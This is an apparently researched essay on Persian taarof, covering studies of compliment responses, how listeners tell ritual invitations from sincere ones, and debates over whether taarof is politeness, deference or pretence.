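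In his 2008 study, Sharifian gave the test to Persian speakers in Iran who were learning English. They answered in English and, two weeks later, in Persian. Some answers that reflected shekasteh-nafsi in English showed no trace of it in Persian. If the learners had simply carried their Persian manners over into English, they should have been at least as modest in Persian. Their modesty also seemed to depend on the situation. Because everyone answered in English first, the differences between the two versions may partly come from answering the same questions a second time, perhaps with less patience.

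Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville compared three groups, each with five men and five women, all over thirty:

- Persians living in Tehran, with little or no experience of living in an English-speaking country
- Persians who had lived in Australia for at least five years and worked or socialised with Australians
- Anglo-Australians born in Australia

All three groups answered in English. The questionnaire had 15 compliments, three each on appearance, skill, achievement, possessions and personality. The researchers sorted the replies into the types on Herbert's list. The table gives each type as a percentage of the replies they counted in each group.

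| Type of reply | Persians in Iran | Persians in Australia | Anglo-Australians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking | 39.8 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Agreeing with the praise | 17.1 | 21.7 | 18.9 |
| Going further than the praise | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Telling the story behind the thing praised | 1.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the credit to someone or something else | 6.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Returning the compliment | 13.7 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
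| Playing the praise down | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Questioning it ("Really?") | 4.7 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Disagreeing | 5.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Qualifying the praise | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Not acknowledging it | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offering the object, or otherwise treating the praise as a request | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The Persians in Iran disagreed with compliments most often, but still only 5.7 per cent of the time. That is about 12 disagreements, compared with about 3 from the Persians in Australia and 7 from the Anglo-Australians. Two or three unusually modest people in Tehran could have produced that gap. Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville did no significance tests and say their results may not apply to Persians or Australians in general.

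All three groups gave thanks about equally often, in about 40 per cent of their replies. An answer that thanked the speaker and then returned the compliment counted as two replies, which is how the researchers counted 666 replies in at most 450 answers (30 people answering 15 questions each). For the Persians in Iran, the figures suggest that a little over half of the answers included thanks, many of them probably with something added.

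The table may well understate Persian modesty. The participants were writing in English, and English classes teach "thank you" as the standard answer. Also, 12 of the 15 compliments came from friends, and the Persians in Iran accepted praise for achievements more easily from a friend than from a teacher or their mother. Sharifian's questionnaire probably overstated modesty, because seven of its ten compliments were about skills or achievements, which shekasteh-nafsi discourages people from boasting about, and none were about appearance or personality.

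The Persians in Australia answered more like Anglo-Australians in some ways. They more often told the story behind the thing being complimented (how cheap the haircut was, say), though this could reflect better English. They never offered anyone their house or car, whereas some participants in Iran did, translating *qābele nadāre* into English. They may even have avoided disagreement more than the Anglo-Australians did. The counts are tiny, but comments on their questionnaires make it plausible that some were overcorrecting.

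The Anglo-Australians had their own ways of avoiding praise. One of them answered a compliment on a car with "Thank you. It's leased!" Women whose friends admired their new haircut tended to credit the hairdresser. In another item, the participant is going on a trip, and a friend asks what she will do without them and adds, "You're such a good friend!" Most Anglo-Australians answered only the question, for instance by promising to email. Most of the Persians thanked the friend and said something equally warm in return.

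Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville conclude that Persians are more comfortable with compliments than Anglo-Australians are, so it would be a mistake to contrast modest Persians with confident Australians. The Persians seem to have more set phrases for expressing modesty and to be happier to return a compliment.

### What people write and what they say

All of these figures come from people imagining what they would say. Questionnaires are popular because a researcher can give everyone the same situation and collect many answers quickly. But people may write what they think they ought to say, and an ideal like shekasteh-nafsi seems especially likely to influence what they write. Respondents also write only one turn, so a questionnaire can't show whether the guest insists the food was delicious and the cook finally says thank you.

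*A Systematic Review of Compliments among Iranian Persian Speakers* (Derakhshan, Eslami and Chalak, 2020) describes a 2014 study in which Eslami and Mirzaei compared written and oral versions of such a test. Students who answered aloud gave longer, more elaborate replies and used more spoken forms. Those who answered in writing mixed formal and informal language within a single situation. Eslami and Mirzaei concluded that written tests may be unsuitable for Persian because spoken and written Persian differ so much.

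*Cross-Cultural Study of Compliment Responses* gave a written test to 110 people, including Persian learners of English and native speakers of Persian and of American English, then checked it by interviewing Persian learners of English. Such interviews can clarify what someone meant by an answer, but they can't establish that the person would have said it in a real conversation.

For *Compliment response strategies used by Iranian Persian speakers* (2021), Eslami and Derakhshan collected naturally occurring compliments and replies from 123 Iranian students of English literature and English teaching. Acceptance was the most common response, followed closely by evasion and rejection. They concluded that shekasteh-nafsi was not the predominant schema, and suggested that technological, social and cultural changes may have affected how Iranians respond to compliments.

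This result seriously challenges the view that Persian speakers habitually deflect praise. But the participants were university students who had chosen to study English, so they were probably more familiar than most Iranians with English ways of answering a compliment. They were also young, like the high-school students who accepted praise in the 2017 comparison of generations. Shopkeepers or grandparents might respond quite differently. And since acceptance led only narrowly, many of the university students must still have deflected compliments.

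Collecting natural talk has drawbacks as well. Derakhshan and colleagues point out that fieldworkers who write down a compliment after hearing it depend on their memory. Recordings are more accurate, but researchers can't easily control the age and rank of the speakers, and they have to record a lot of talk to capture enough compliments. No single method settles how often Iranians deflect praise, but both the studies of real talk and the questionnaires found that acceptance is common, at least among the people who took part.

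### When thanks is enough

Persian speakers can therefore answer many compliments with plain thanks, without disparaging what was praised. This is probably safest between friends, among younger people and when the compliment is about appearance. About half of the participants in each of Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville's groups began their answers to compliments on appearance with thanks.

A fuller reply is usually due when an older or more senior person praises an achievement. Even then, instead of giving thanks, the Persians in Iran seem to have avoided agreeing with the praise. Someone who isn't sure what to say to a former teacher can thank him and mention his help. *A Sociopragmatic Analysis of Compliment Responses in Persian* also links replies to hierarchy and solidarity, and adds kinship as a separate influence. Kinship helps explain why the participants in Iran didn't agree with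 the mother in the questionnaire when she praised their prize-winning work, though she is as close to them as any friend.

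## How does a listener tell a ritual offer from a sincere one?

A ritual offer is one the listener should decline, at least at first, and it can sound exactly like a sincere one. Iranians rely largely on context to tell the two apart, and they don't always succeed. Beeman writes in Encyclopaedia Iranica that Iranians value generosity so highly that it is often difficult to know which offers are genuine.

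English speakers make ritual offers too, though fewer of them. "Let's do lunch sometime" is often one, and the usual answer, "Yes, let's", doesn't commit either person. *Ostensible invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) explains how two people can both know that an invitation isn't serious when neither of them says so. Most research on Persian invitations has started from that account.

### Invitations that nobody expects to take up

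Their main example involves Ross and Cathy, who were dating and had planned to study together one Friday evening. Ross's friends then invited him to a men's night out in Berkeley that same evening. He rang Cathy to cancel, told her the new plan and asked, "Do you want to come?" She answered, "That's all right. I'll pass." Both later said that Ross hadn't meant her to accept and had expected her to realize this.

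Isaacs and Clark call this an ostensible invitation, their term for a ritual one, and give it five properties. Ross pretended to be sincere. He and Cathy both recognised the pretence, and each knew that the other did. Cathy played along by answering as if the invitation were real. Ross's unstated purpose was to let her know that he still enjoyed her company without raising the awkward question of whether she was offended.

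The remaining property is ambivalence. If Cathy had asked, "Do you really mean it?", Ross could not honestly have said yes or no. He didn't want her there that night, but he would have on a different evening. Someone who is being ironic can answer no. A ritual invitation also differs from a lie, because a liar doesn't want the other person to notice the pretense.

An ordinary invitation makes people believe that the inviter wants them at the event, and also makes them feel liked. With a ritual invitation, the circumstances rule out that belief, but the person can still feel liked. Ross even took a small risk to make Cathy feel liked, since she might have said yes.

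Isaacs and Clark list seven signs that an invitation is ritual. The inviter may choose an event that the other person can't or won't attend, or invite them only after they have hinted or overheard the plans. He may give no reason to come beyond courtesy, drop the matter after one refusal, or leave the time and place vague. He may hedge with "well" or "I guess", and he may mumble, pause or look away. A student called Peter showed several of these signs when he invited a bystander to a film, ending with "I mean it really doesn't matter."

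### The same signs in Persian

*Invitations in Persian and English* (Eslami, 2005) compares the defining features of genuine and ritual invitations in the two languages. *Invitations*, a teaching page from CARLA at the University of Minnesota based partly on that article, explains that people are expected to extend both kinds several times, out of consideration for each other's face, and that the expected sequence varies between languages. If an Iranian host repeats both kinds, a guest can't learn much about whether an invitation is sincere from hearing it twice.

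In *A Comparative Study of Ostensible Invitations in English and Persian*, Dastpak and Mollaei (2011) collected 240 exchanges, mainly from students in Jahrom and Shiraz. They discarded 27 and compared the rest with the English examples in Isaacs and Clark's article, 72 sincere and 72 insincere invitations that American students had recorded or recalled. The table shows how often each sign appeared, in per cent.

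| Sign | English, ritual | English, sincere | Persian, ritual | Persian, sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something makes acceptance unlikely | 44 | 7 | 48 | 7.5 |
| The invitation follows a hint or an overheard plan | 75 | 19 | 40 | 14 |
| The inviter gives no reason beyond courtesy | 82 | 47 | 28 | 3 |
| The inviter doesn't ask again after a hesitation or refusal | 82 | 26 | 30 | 14 |
| The inviter leaves time and place vague | 69 | 8 | – | – |
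| The inviter hedges | 42 | 19 | 48 | 7 |
| The inviter mumbles, pauses or looks away | 61 | 1 | – | – |

The Persian percentages are rough because Dastpak and Mollaei's totals change from one sign to the next. They had no video, so they did not analyse delivery. They did count vague and specific arrangements, but their comparison with English on this point is unusable because they misread Isaacs and Clark's figures, reporting 11 vague ritual invitations as specific.

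English and Persian speakers differed considerably in how often they asked again after an invitee hesitated or refused. English-speaking inviters asked again in 17 of 23 sincere cases and 7 of 39 ritual ones, while Persian inviters did so in 72 of 84 sincere cases and 52 of 74 ritual ones. One sentence in Dastpak and Mollaei's text gives the opposite result for Persian ritual invitations, but their table and discussion both support these counts.

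Suppose a guest thinks an invitation is equally likely to be sincere or ritual, declines it, and hears it again. By these counts, an English-speaking guest should now be about 80 per cent confident that it is sincere, but a Persian-speaking guest only about 55 per cent. The Persian-speaking guest learns more if the host lets the matter drop, because the chance that the invitation was ritual then rises from 50 to about 67 per cent.

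Dastpak and Mollaei consider a stated reason for coming a weak sign of sincerity in Persian, since many ritual invitations included one. But hardly any sincere invitations lacked one, so a missing reason should still make a guest suspicious. Persian inviters apparently put more effort into making a ritual invitation look sincere.

For his University of Isfahan master's dissertation, published in Language in India, Salmani-Nodoushan ran a larger study in which 45 field workers reported 566 ritual and 607 genuine invitations in Persian. He concluded that ritual invitations follow the same norms in Persian as in English, and that the inviter's sex, age and social class affect which kind they extend. This is compatible with Dastpak and Mollaei's results, because both languages can have the same signs even if those signs are weaker in one of them.

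Hosts can find refusals just as difficult to interpret. Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, observed how people turned down genuine offers. The signs on Isaacs and Clark's list appeared in ritual refusals but didn't always distinguish them from real ones. She connects ritual refusals with *rudarbaayesti*, or reserve, which may lead a guest to refuse a second helping while still hungry.

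### What else a listener can go by

A specific time and place is good evidence that an invitation is sincere in English, and probably in Persian too. Someone who says "Come on Thursday at eight" may have to host the guest that day, whereas "You must come and see us" doesn't commit the speaker to a date.

Preparation is harder to fake. For *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, Koutlaki (2002) recorded conversations among Iranians in Tehran and London and interviewed native speakers about politeness. In one recording, a man is returning money that a close friend lent him two days earlier to buy a car. The friend keeps saying he doesn't need it, but the borrower points out that he even got it from the bank in fifty-pound notes. He has plainly prepared to repay the loan, and his friend eventually takes the money.

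Sometimes a listener can tell from the circumstances that an offer is ritual, without having to study its wording. One man told Koutlaki that his wife's aunt, who was unmarried, always offered him a bed for the night when he visited, though they both knew that he had to refuse. Koutlaki still regards the offer as a real expression of warmth.

How much the giver would lose matters for the same reason. A shopkeeper makes his living by selling things, so he can't mean it when he tells every customer that the goods are free. A host who offers tea from a full pot loses almost nothing if the guest accepts. It seems sensible for a listener to consider whether the other person could comfortably follow through if the offer were accepted.

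Closeness is a less reliable guide, because close friends practise taarof too, like the two men arguing over the loan. Shared history probably helps more, because a friend may know that there is no food in the house, or that the host has been cooking since noon.

Voice and gesture ought to help, and in Isaacs and Clark's figures for English they appear to help a great deal. But they counted only the cues students happened to mention, and a student who had decided an invitation was insincere may have been more likely to remember that the speaker had mumbled.

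Iranians who say they can hear when an offer is sincere may well be right, but the Persian research hasn't tested this. It shows that voice and gesture convey part of the courtesy. Farahandouz and Moallemi (2023), in *Multimodal manifestation of ta’ârof in Persian*, studied how the host and guests of an Iranian talk show greeted each other. Gestures helped people lower their own standing and raise the other person's, and age and gender influenced the gestures. *The Intonation of Ta’arof in Persian* analyses 29 taarof expressions from a television series. The characters said *qorbunet beram*, "may I be sacrificed for you", with different intonation depending on the situation.

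### One dinner invitation, twice

Leila and Nasrin work in the same office in Tehran and share a taxi home. At half past seven it stops outside Leila's building, and Leila says, "Come up and have dinner with us." Nasrin thanks her and says she doesn't want to be any trouble. "What trouble?" says Leila. "It's your own home." "You're very kind," says Nasrin, "but I really should be going."

After these four turns, Nasrin still can't tell whether Leila's offer is sincere. Leila has asked twice, as an Iranian host would in either case, and Nasrin has declined twice. The ritual and sincere versions first differ in the fifth turn.

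In the ritual version, Leila says, "I'm not happy about this! You must come one of these evenings." She sounds insistent, but she has added nothing about tonight, and "one of these evenings" commits neither of them to a visit. Nasrin replies that it is Leila's turn to visit her. Leila sends her greetings to Nasrin's mother and gets out of the taxi.

In the sincere version, Leila says, "I told Reza this morning that I'd bring you. He's cooked for four, and he'll drive you home at ten." Because Leila and her husband have already planned for her dinner and her ride home, Nasrin can say, "All right, but only for an hour," without seeming too eager.

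If Nasrin still wasn't sure, she could mention an obstacle that Leila could remove. "My mother's expecting me" allows Leila either to let her go or to suggest ringing her mother. This isn't foolproof, because a host who removes every obstacle may be sincere and still not have noticed that the guest wants to go home. In one of Koutlaki's recordings, a guest who is trying to leave refuses fruit because of a sore throat. The hostess replies that she has only apples and bananas, which wouldn't hurt his throat, and he keeps refusing.

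The scene with Leila and Nasrin is invented, and real invitations may be less clear-cut. Leila might have half hoped that Nasrin would come up, even with nothing prepared. Guessing correctly would then matter less. According to Beeman, the giver can feel proud if the other person accepts, and happy to have made the gesture if they manage to refuse.

### The rule of three refusals

Popular advice on taarof is often that a guest should refuse an offer three times, and that the offer is sincere if the host repeats it after that. In some versions, the number is four or five.

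Koutlaki describes a looser convention in which people refuse an offer at least once and often more than once. In a recording from Tehran's Central Bazaar, a man takes a friend and the friend's wife to an acquaintance's shop. When they try to pay, the shopkeeper refuses eight times before taking the money. Under the rule of three, his offer of free goods would have counted as sincere, but all three men knew from the start that he would take payment.

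Koutlaki thinks the shopkeeper refused payment more often than he would have with strangers, because he knew the man who had brought the couple and wanted to honour that man in front of his friend. The number of refusals therefore depended on how much courtesy the shopkeeper felt he owed, and was weak evidence of whether he wanted to be paid.

The rule can also leave a guest hungry. Some people told Koutlaki about guests who go home half hungry because the host didn't press them hard enough. Persian speakers criticize an offer made only once as "dry and empty" taarof, though the host may have been willing to share the food. Other hosts become tiresome because they keep pressing guests who really are full.

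For food that is already on the table, refusing once or twice is still a reasonable habit, because it gives the host a chance to stop offering and a wrong guess does little harm. Counting refusals doesn't help with a shopkeeper's goods, which aren't a gift even if the shopkeeper refuses payment four or eight times. Dastpak and Mollaei's figures can't be used to set a better number of refusals, since they show only whether the inviter asked again.

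### Saying that it isn't taarof

A host can try to end the ritual by saying *taarof nakon*, "don't do taarof". The host can also ask *taarof mikoni?*, "are you doing taarof?", to find out whether the guest is refusing only because people expect it. Speakers can say *bedun-e taarof*, "without taarof", to assure the listener that their own offer is sincere.

Koutlaki remarks that telling people not to do taarof is just another way of doing it. A host who is only pretending to be sincere can hardly admit it when the guest hesitates, so he may use the same words as a sincere host. The shopkeeper in the bazaar swore by God that he was speaking without taarof when he refused payment for the fourth time, but he still expected to be paid.

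He was partly sincere. He lowered his prices as he added them up, asked for 1,500 tomans, and then pushed some of the money back into his acquaintance's hand. The customers got a discount they might not have received if they had simply asked the price and paid it.

Swearing didn't settle anything for the friends with the loan either. After the lender took back the loan, he found extra money for the dinner he had paid for the night before. He refused that too, and both men swore again. This time he eventually took half. The oaths sounded much the same in both arguments, but the men had agreed in advance that the loan would be repaid on Monday and had agreed nothing about the dinner.

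Asking "Do you really mean it?" is unlikely to help, because a courteous person will probably say yes. People do better when they make it easier for the other person to stop refusing. The man in the bazaar told the shopkeeper that it was as if the shop were their own, which Koutlaki interprets as encouragement to name a price, perhaps with a good discount. The borrower told his friend that he would feel more comfortable if the friend took the dinner money, which made taking it a kindness. Neither remark worked at once, but each gave the other person a respectable reason to accept.

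A guest who really doesn't want something can make that clear by giving a specific reason, such as a sore throat, since a guest would say "No, thank you" either way. The reason also lets the host stop offering without seeming stingy, though some hosts will try another dish first.

### Misunderstandings with outsiders

An American who accepts an Iranian's ritual offer may be familiar with insincere invitations such as "let's do lunch." But at home, a host who asks again after a refusal usually wants him to come. In Iran, a host may also repeat a ritual invitation, so the American may think it is sincere and accept in good faith.

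Iranians abroad can make the opposite mistake. An Iranian guest in London might decline a sandwich he wants and wait for his host to offer it again. The host, who has been taught to take no for an answer, puts the plate away out of respect for his wishes, but her single offer could easily seem dry and empty to him.

Thanks can also cause confusion. In English, "Thank you, that's very kind" normally accepts an offer, but Koutlaki found that Persian speakers often use such phrases to refuse one. The two men in the bazaar thanked the shopkeeper almost every time he refused their money, and kept trying to pay. Anyone who followed only the words might have thought they had accepted the goods as a gift.

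Listeners can misread even a "how are you?" In *A conversational analytical study of telephone conversation openings*, Taleghani-Nikazm (2002) compared how Iranians and Germans begin telephone calls. She found that Iranians extend the ritual question into an exchange about each other's families. Germans often leave the question out. When they do ask it, they use it to invite the other person to raise a topic, and the other person doesn't ask it back. An Iranian caller could therefore find a German abrupt for getting straight to the point, while a German who hears a string of questions about his parents may start answering them sincerely.

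## Is taarof politeness, deference or pretence?

A man called Reza drove his friend Ali home at about eleven one night. Ali's family weren't expecting a guest. At the front door Ali said *befarmā*, the familiar singular of the word Iranians use to usher people in, and Reza answered with a set phrase of thanks. Ali said, "Come in." Reza thanked him again and said he had to go because he had something to do. After these two refusals, Ali asked a third time, telling Reza to come in just for a minute and then go.

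Izadi recorded two friends, Reza and Ali, saying goodnight. Reza said goodbye and held out his hand, but Ali wouldn't shake it and asked, "Are you doing taarof?" Reza swore by God that he wasn't and sent his greetings to the family. Ali held out his own hand only after that. The two men called themselves each other's servants and parted.

One well-known theory of politeness implies that Ali's third invitation put pressure on Reza. Several linguists who study Persian think the invitation honoured him. A foreigner watching from the car might have thought that Ali was pretending.

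### Pressure on the guest

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the theory in *Politeness* (1987), a book they first published as a long chapter in 1978. They worked mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and concluded that people everywhere have two kinds of face. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without other people getting in the way. Positive face is the wish to have others like us and approve of what we want. ("Negative" here refers only to the absence of interference.)

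Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request threatens the listener's negative face, and a criticism threatens the listener's positive face. Brown and Levinson proposed that a speaker judges how serious the threat is by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power the listener has over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition their culture considers the act. Nobody calculates this sum with real numbers, but it helps predict how directly people will ask for something. A woman can say "pass the salt" to her sister because all three terms are small. A student who wants a professor to read forty pages by Monday will probably apologise, hedge or only hint, and may decide not to ask.

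Brown and Levinson count offers as threats to the listener's negative face. Koutlaki explains that an offer presses the listener to say whether he wants something and may leave him in the speaker's debt. Giving thanks threatens the thanker's own negative face, because it admits the debt. Brown and Levinson don't discuss refusals of offers, but Koutlaki infers that a refusal ought to threaten the positive face of the person who made the offer, since it suggests that what was offered isn't worth having.

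On this theory, Ali's third invitation is harder on Reza than the first, because Reza has already said he must go and now has to defend a decision about his own evening. He refuses four times, gives a reason and swears an oath before he can get out of something neither man wants.

The theory also fits Ali's wording. He and Reza are close friends, and neither has power over the other, so Ali can say "come in" without hedging. When he asks again, he says it will take only a minute, which makes the imposition smaller.

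It is less clear why Ali invited Reza at all. If an invitation threatens a guest's freedom, the considerate thing to do at eleven at night is to thank Reza for the lift and say goodnight. Brown and Levinson could answer that not inviting Reza would hurt his positive face, because he might conclude that Ali didn't want his company. That seems right, but their formula measures only how serious it is to do something, not how serious it would be to leave it undone, so it can't show whether a third invitation does more good than harm.

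### Respect for both people

In her 1997 doctoral thesis, Koutlaki examined how far Brown and Levinson's theory applies to Persian. She concluded in a 2002 article that offers and thanks among Iranians do nearly the opposite of what the theory describes, because they raise the face of both people. She proposed calling them "face enhancing acts".

She recorded about 60 people in Tehran, from their early twenties to their late sixties, including two blacksmiths, a schoolteacher, a journalist and several shopkeepers. In London she recorded five Iranian families who knew one another. Most of these people already knew her as a friend, a former colleague or a relative's wife, and she thinks they hardly changed their behaviour because of the recorder. She also informally interviewed 20 individuals and 10 university students about what politeness meant to them.

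Two ideas came up repeatedly as important in their answers, *shakhsiat* and *ehteram*. *Shakhsiat* is a person's standing, character and self-respect, and it depends on behaviour, education and upbringing. Iranians call a polite person *bā-shakhsiat* ("with *shakhsiat*") and an offensive one *bi-shakhsiat* ("without *shakhsiat*"). *Ehteram* is respect, which Sahragard's informants named as a part of taarof. A speaker shows it through forms of address, ritual courtesy and other conventions that suit the listener's age and position.

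A person who shows *ehteram* to someone else also displays his own *shakhsiat*. Iranians describe elevating another person in conversation as "giving" them *shakhsiat*. In Koutlaki's view, *shakhsiat* itself changes little over a person's life, whereas *ehteram* passes from speaker to listener and a speaker can withhold it.

Brown and Levinson's positive face sounds similar, but it starts from what an individual wants. Koutlaki argues that Persian face depends mainly on whether a person keeps to the norms, and that bad behaviour damages the whole family's face too. She cites Beeman's observation that three Persian insults are near synonyms: "without manners", "without honour" and "without a father and mother". Parents teach the norms early. In one of Koutlaki's recordings, a mother asks her three-year-old son, who is eating sweets in front of a visitor, whether he has offered any to "auntie".

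Iranians rely on relatives and friends for a bed in a strange town, a loan or an introduction, and call the resulting obligation *mennat*. According to Koutlaki, they regard such debts as a normal part of dealing with people rather than a burden. If so, one of the main reasons for calling an offer a threat, that it creates a debt, largely disappears.

At Ali's door, the third invitation gives Reza *ehteram* and also shows that Ali is generous even at a late hour. When Reza refuses, he raises Ali by thanking him for the honour, and himself by showing that he is too considerate to walk in on a family at eleven at night. Koutlaki's main objection to Brown and Levinson is that they would assign each of these remarks only one of its two functions.

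The two theories also differ over what would have happened if Ali had given up after one refusal. Brown and Levinson's account of offers suggests that Reza would have been relieved, while Koutlaki's suggests that he might have felt slighted. Persian usage supports Koutlaki's account, since speakers have a stock complaint about the host who makes a "dry and empty" offer only once.

Koutlaki's recordings leave little doubt that Iranians insist and refuse at length and stay on good terms, but they can't show how a guest feels on hearing the fourth offer. She infers that partly from her interviews, in which people also complained about tiresome hosts. She limits her conclusion to friends, relatives and acquaintances, who made up nearly all of her sample.

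### Where deference comes in

Some scholars of Japanese have objected to Brown and Levinson for a different reason. Koutlaki reports that a speaker of Japanese who remarks that today is Saturday has to choose a verb form that suits the listener's status. The remark imposes on nobody, so the speaker can't be softening a threat. In a 1986 comparison of Japanese and American English, Hill and colleagues called this "discernment", meaning that the speaker recognises the situation and uses the form it requires. They contrasted it with "volition", in which speakers choose from a wider range of forms to convey their intentions. They expected to find both in every language, in different proportions.

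Koutlaki thinks Persian speakers, like Japanese speakers, raise their own face by keeping to the norms. Much of taarof works by discernment. A clerk who calls his own speech a "petition" and the director's a "command" is following convention rather than making up a compliment, and the director would notice only if the clerk stopped. This is the part of taarof that Beeman's definition describes best.

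Deference doesn't explain much of what happens between Ali and Reza. They are equals, and both end up taking the servant's place, so their humble words don't rank either man above the other. No rule of deference obliged Ali to refuse a handshake, either. Widening "deference" to mean giving anyone, friends included, the respect they are due would cover the scene, but the word would then mean about the same as Koutlaki's *ehteram*.

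### In defence of Brown and Levinson

Defenders of the theory have a good reply to Koutlaki, part of which is in *Politeness* itself. Brown and Levinson say that when a listener is anxious about imposing on the speaker, the speaker can be polite by inviting the imposition outright. The firmer the invitation, the more polite it is, so long as it harms no one's face in another way. They expected to find this in all languages, and gave welcomes and offers as examples.

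This describes an Iranian guest fairly well. Reza may refuse at first because he is reserved, or because he does not want to disturb the household. When Ali insists, he is telling Reza that he need not hold back out of concern for the family's privacy. On this reading, Ali is protecting Reza from embarrassment, and the theory can explain insistent hosts without revision.

A defender can also point to R, which Brown and Levinson expected to vary between cultures. A repeated offer could then be a much smaller imposition in Tehran than in Toronto, and the theory would not have to change. The defender can add that a single act may threaten one kind of face and support the other, which is roughly what people mean when they call a host kind but exhausting.

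These replies save the theory but make it harder to test. If an invitation can be a threat or a relief, and R can take whatever value the culture requires, the theory fits both a host who insists and one who doesn't. Koutlaki's claim is more testable because it implies that guests will mind when a host gives up early, and the Persian idiom supports it. But the tiresome hosts in her interviews are easier to explain with negative face, since a guest would hardly tire of being honoured unless he also wanted to be left alone.

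The same words most likely start as an honour and turn into pressure once the guest has made it clear that he really means to go. Ali apparently thought so too. He resisted Reza's reason and his outstretched hand, but gave way to the oath.

### Closeness with some distance left

Koutlaki and Eslami found that taarof enhances face, while Nanbakhsh argued in a 2009 conference paper that it threatens face, especially when people exaggerate it. Izadi thinks they contradict each other because both sides wrongly treat face as something that belongs to an individual, who can gain or lose it. He instead uses the communication scholar Robert Arundale's definition of face as the degree of connection and separation that two people produce together as they talk.

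Taarof produces some closeness and some distance. By inviting Reza in, Ali tells him that his house is open to him. Both men treat the invitation as ritual, so they also keep enough distance for Ali's family to go to bed. If Reza had come in, the women of the household would have had to cover their heads or leave the room. In Izadi's view, a sincere invitation that Reza accepted would have brought the two men closer, and not inviting him at all would have left them further apart.

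Two common complaints support him. People say "he didn't even do an empty taarof" of someone who didn't invite them at all, and "he did just an empty taarof" when they expected a real invitation and got a ritual one. So the same invitation can please one person and hurt another, depending on what each expected. A theory that labels ritual invitations as good or bad for face in general can't account for both complaints.

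Izadi uses conversation analysis, and some of his best evidence is the timing of the turns. Sincere refusals usually come with a pause or some hedging, but Reza's first refusal follows without a gap, which suggests that he immediately took the invitation as ritual. However, Izadi also relies on facts that aren't in the talk, such as the hour and the unprepared family, and he says what Ali intended, although the method is supposed to leave intentions aside. He is probably right about Ali, given his knowledge of the setting, but an analyst who had only the recording couldn't have been sure.

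Connection and separation look like positive and negative face, and a defender of Brown and Levinson might say that Izadi has renamed them. But in his account, both friends want separation and produce it together, and neither imposes it on the other or defends himself against it.

### The charge of lying

All of these accounts treat Ali's invitation as a courtesy, but someone could accept any of them and still object that it was dishonest, just as people would call a salesman a liar if he talked like Ali. Ali urged Reza to come in when he almost certainly didn't want him to. He also tried to sound sincere, dropping the polite *befarmā* for a blunt "come in" and asking whether Reza was the one doing taarof.

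An international student training as a nurse in Iran gave the usual answer to the charge in an interview for *Culture of patient care among international nursing students*. The student had gradually learned that Iranians sometimes say things that "may not be true, but it's not a lie". People normally use "lie" for a false statement that the speaker wants someone to believe. Ali didn't want Reza to believe him, because Reza would then have come in and Ali would have had to wake the household.

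Reza probably did intend to go home, which was the only thing anyone swore to that night. Ali may well have meant part of what his invitation conveyed, that he was grateful for the lift and that Reza was generally welcome in his home. The rest was what Isaacs and Clark call an ostensible invitation.

This defence works only when both people know the convention and can tell that it applies. The same nursing student found it hard to tell whether a patient was really refusing something or only hesitating to ask for it, and a mistake could leave the patient without help. Ghaderi warns that Westerners may take ritual insistence for dishonesty. They would be wrong about the Iranian's intent, but they could still come away with a false belief. Iranians themselves sometimes can't tell either. If a host takes a guest's ritual refusal as a real one and the guest goes home hungry, the host has believed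 something untrue, although nobody set out to deceive him.

Beeman took up sincerity again in his 2001 article *Emotion and Sincerity in Persian Discourse*. As its subtitle indicates, he treats conveying an inner state as something speakers have to accomplish. Drawing on the article, Izadi writes that people can't always put others first, so they may keep up the appearance of doing so in what they say.

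In Encyclopaedia Iranica, Beeman describes much taarof as completely sincere and says some people are skilled enough to make it sound that way. Revered teachers and parents are owed such language, and many Iranians surely mean it when they use it with them. Others use it to flatter or deceive. Beeman considers this ambiguity part of taarof's charm. An observer can agree with that more easily than someone who has to work out whether a particular compliment is real, because a good flatterer can also learn to sound sincere.

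### What children think

Whether taarof seems dishonest may depend on where a person grew up. Shohoudi Mojdehi's McGill University doctoral thesis, *Cultural differences and moral evaluations of lie- and truth-telling* (2019), compared the judgements of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11. She recruited 180 children in Tehran, 180 Canadian children in Montreal and 60 children born in Montreal to Persian parents, and dropped four cases from the analysis.

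Each child heard 20 short stories, four of them about taarof. In one of these, a girl proudly wears a new ring to school. Her friend admires it, and the girl offers it to her, saying she doesn't need it any more. "Oh, no. Do you really mean it?" asks the friend. In one version the girl replies, "Yes, it's all yours." In the other she says she is sorry, but she really loves the ring and wants to keep it.

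The children rated what the girl said from 1 (very, very bad) to 6 (very, very good), and ratings of 4 and above meant "good". Four other stories were about modesty. In one, a girl who has to stay indoors at break tidies the classroom, then says no when a classmate asks whether she did it. The table gives the average ratings for the taarof stories and for these modest denials.

| What the character says | Children | Age 5 | Age 7 | Age 9 | Age 11 |
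|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's all yours" | Tehran | 4.70 | 4.35 | 4.66 | 5.04 |
| | Canadian | 4.86 | 4.64 | 5.02 | 5.15 |
| | Persian-Canadian | 4.76 | 4.04 | 5.00 | 5.66 |
| "I want to keep it" | Tehran | 2.36 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| | Canadian | 2.54 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| | Persian-Canadian | 3.94 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Denying a good deed | Tehran | 1.11 | 1.55 | 4.11 | 4.63 |
| | Canadian | 1.98 | 2.32 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
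| | Persian-Canadian | 1.05 | 1.42 | 1.85 | 3.03 |

Shohoudi Mojdehi concludes that the children in Tehran rated the false offer more favourably than the two groups in Montreal, increasingly so with age, and that both Montreal groups rated it negatively. But in her own averages, the Canadian children rated the offer as good at every age, and always slightly higher than the children in Tehran did. Some averages elsewhere in the thesis are above 6, which is impossible on this scale, so there are errors somewhere. Her main result about taarof therefore isn't safe to rely on.

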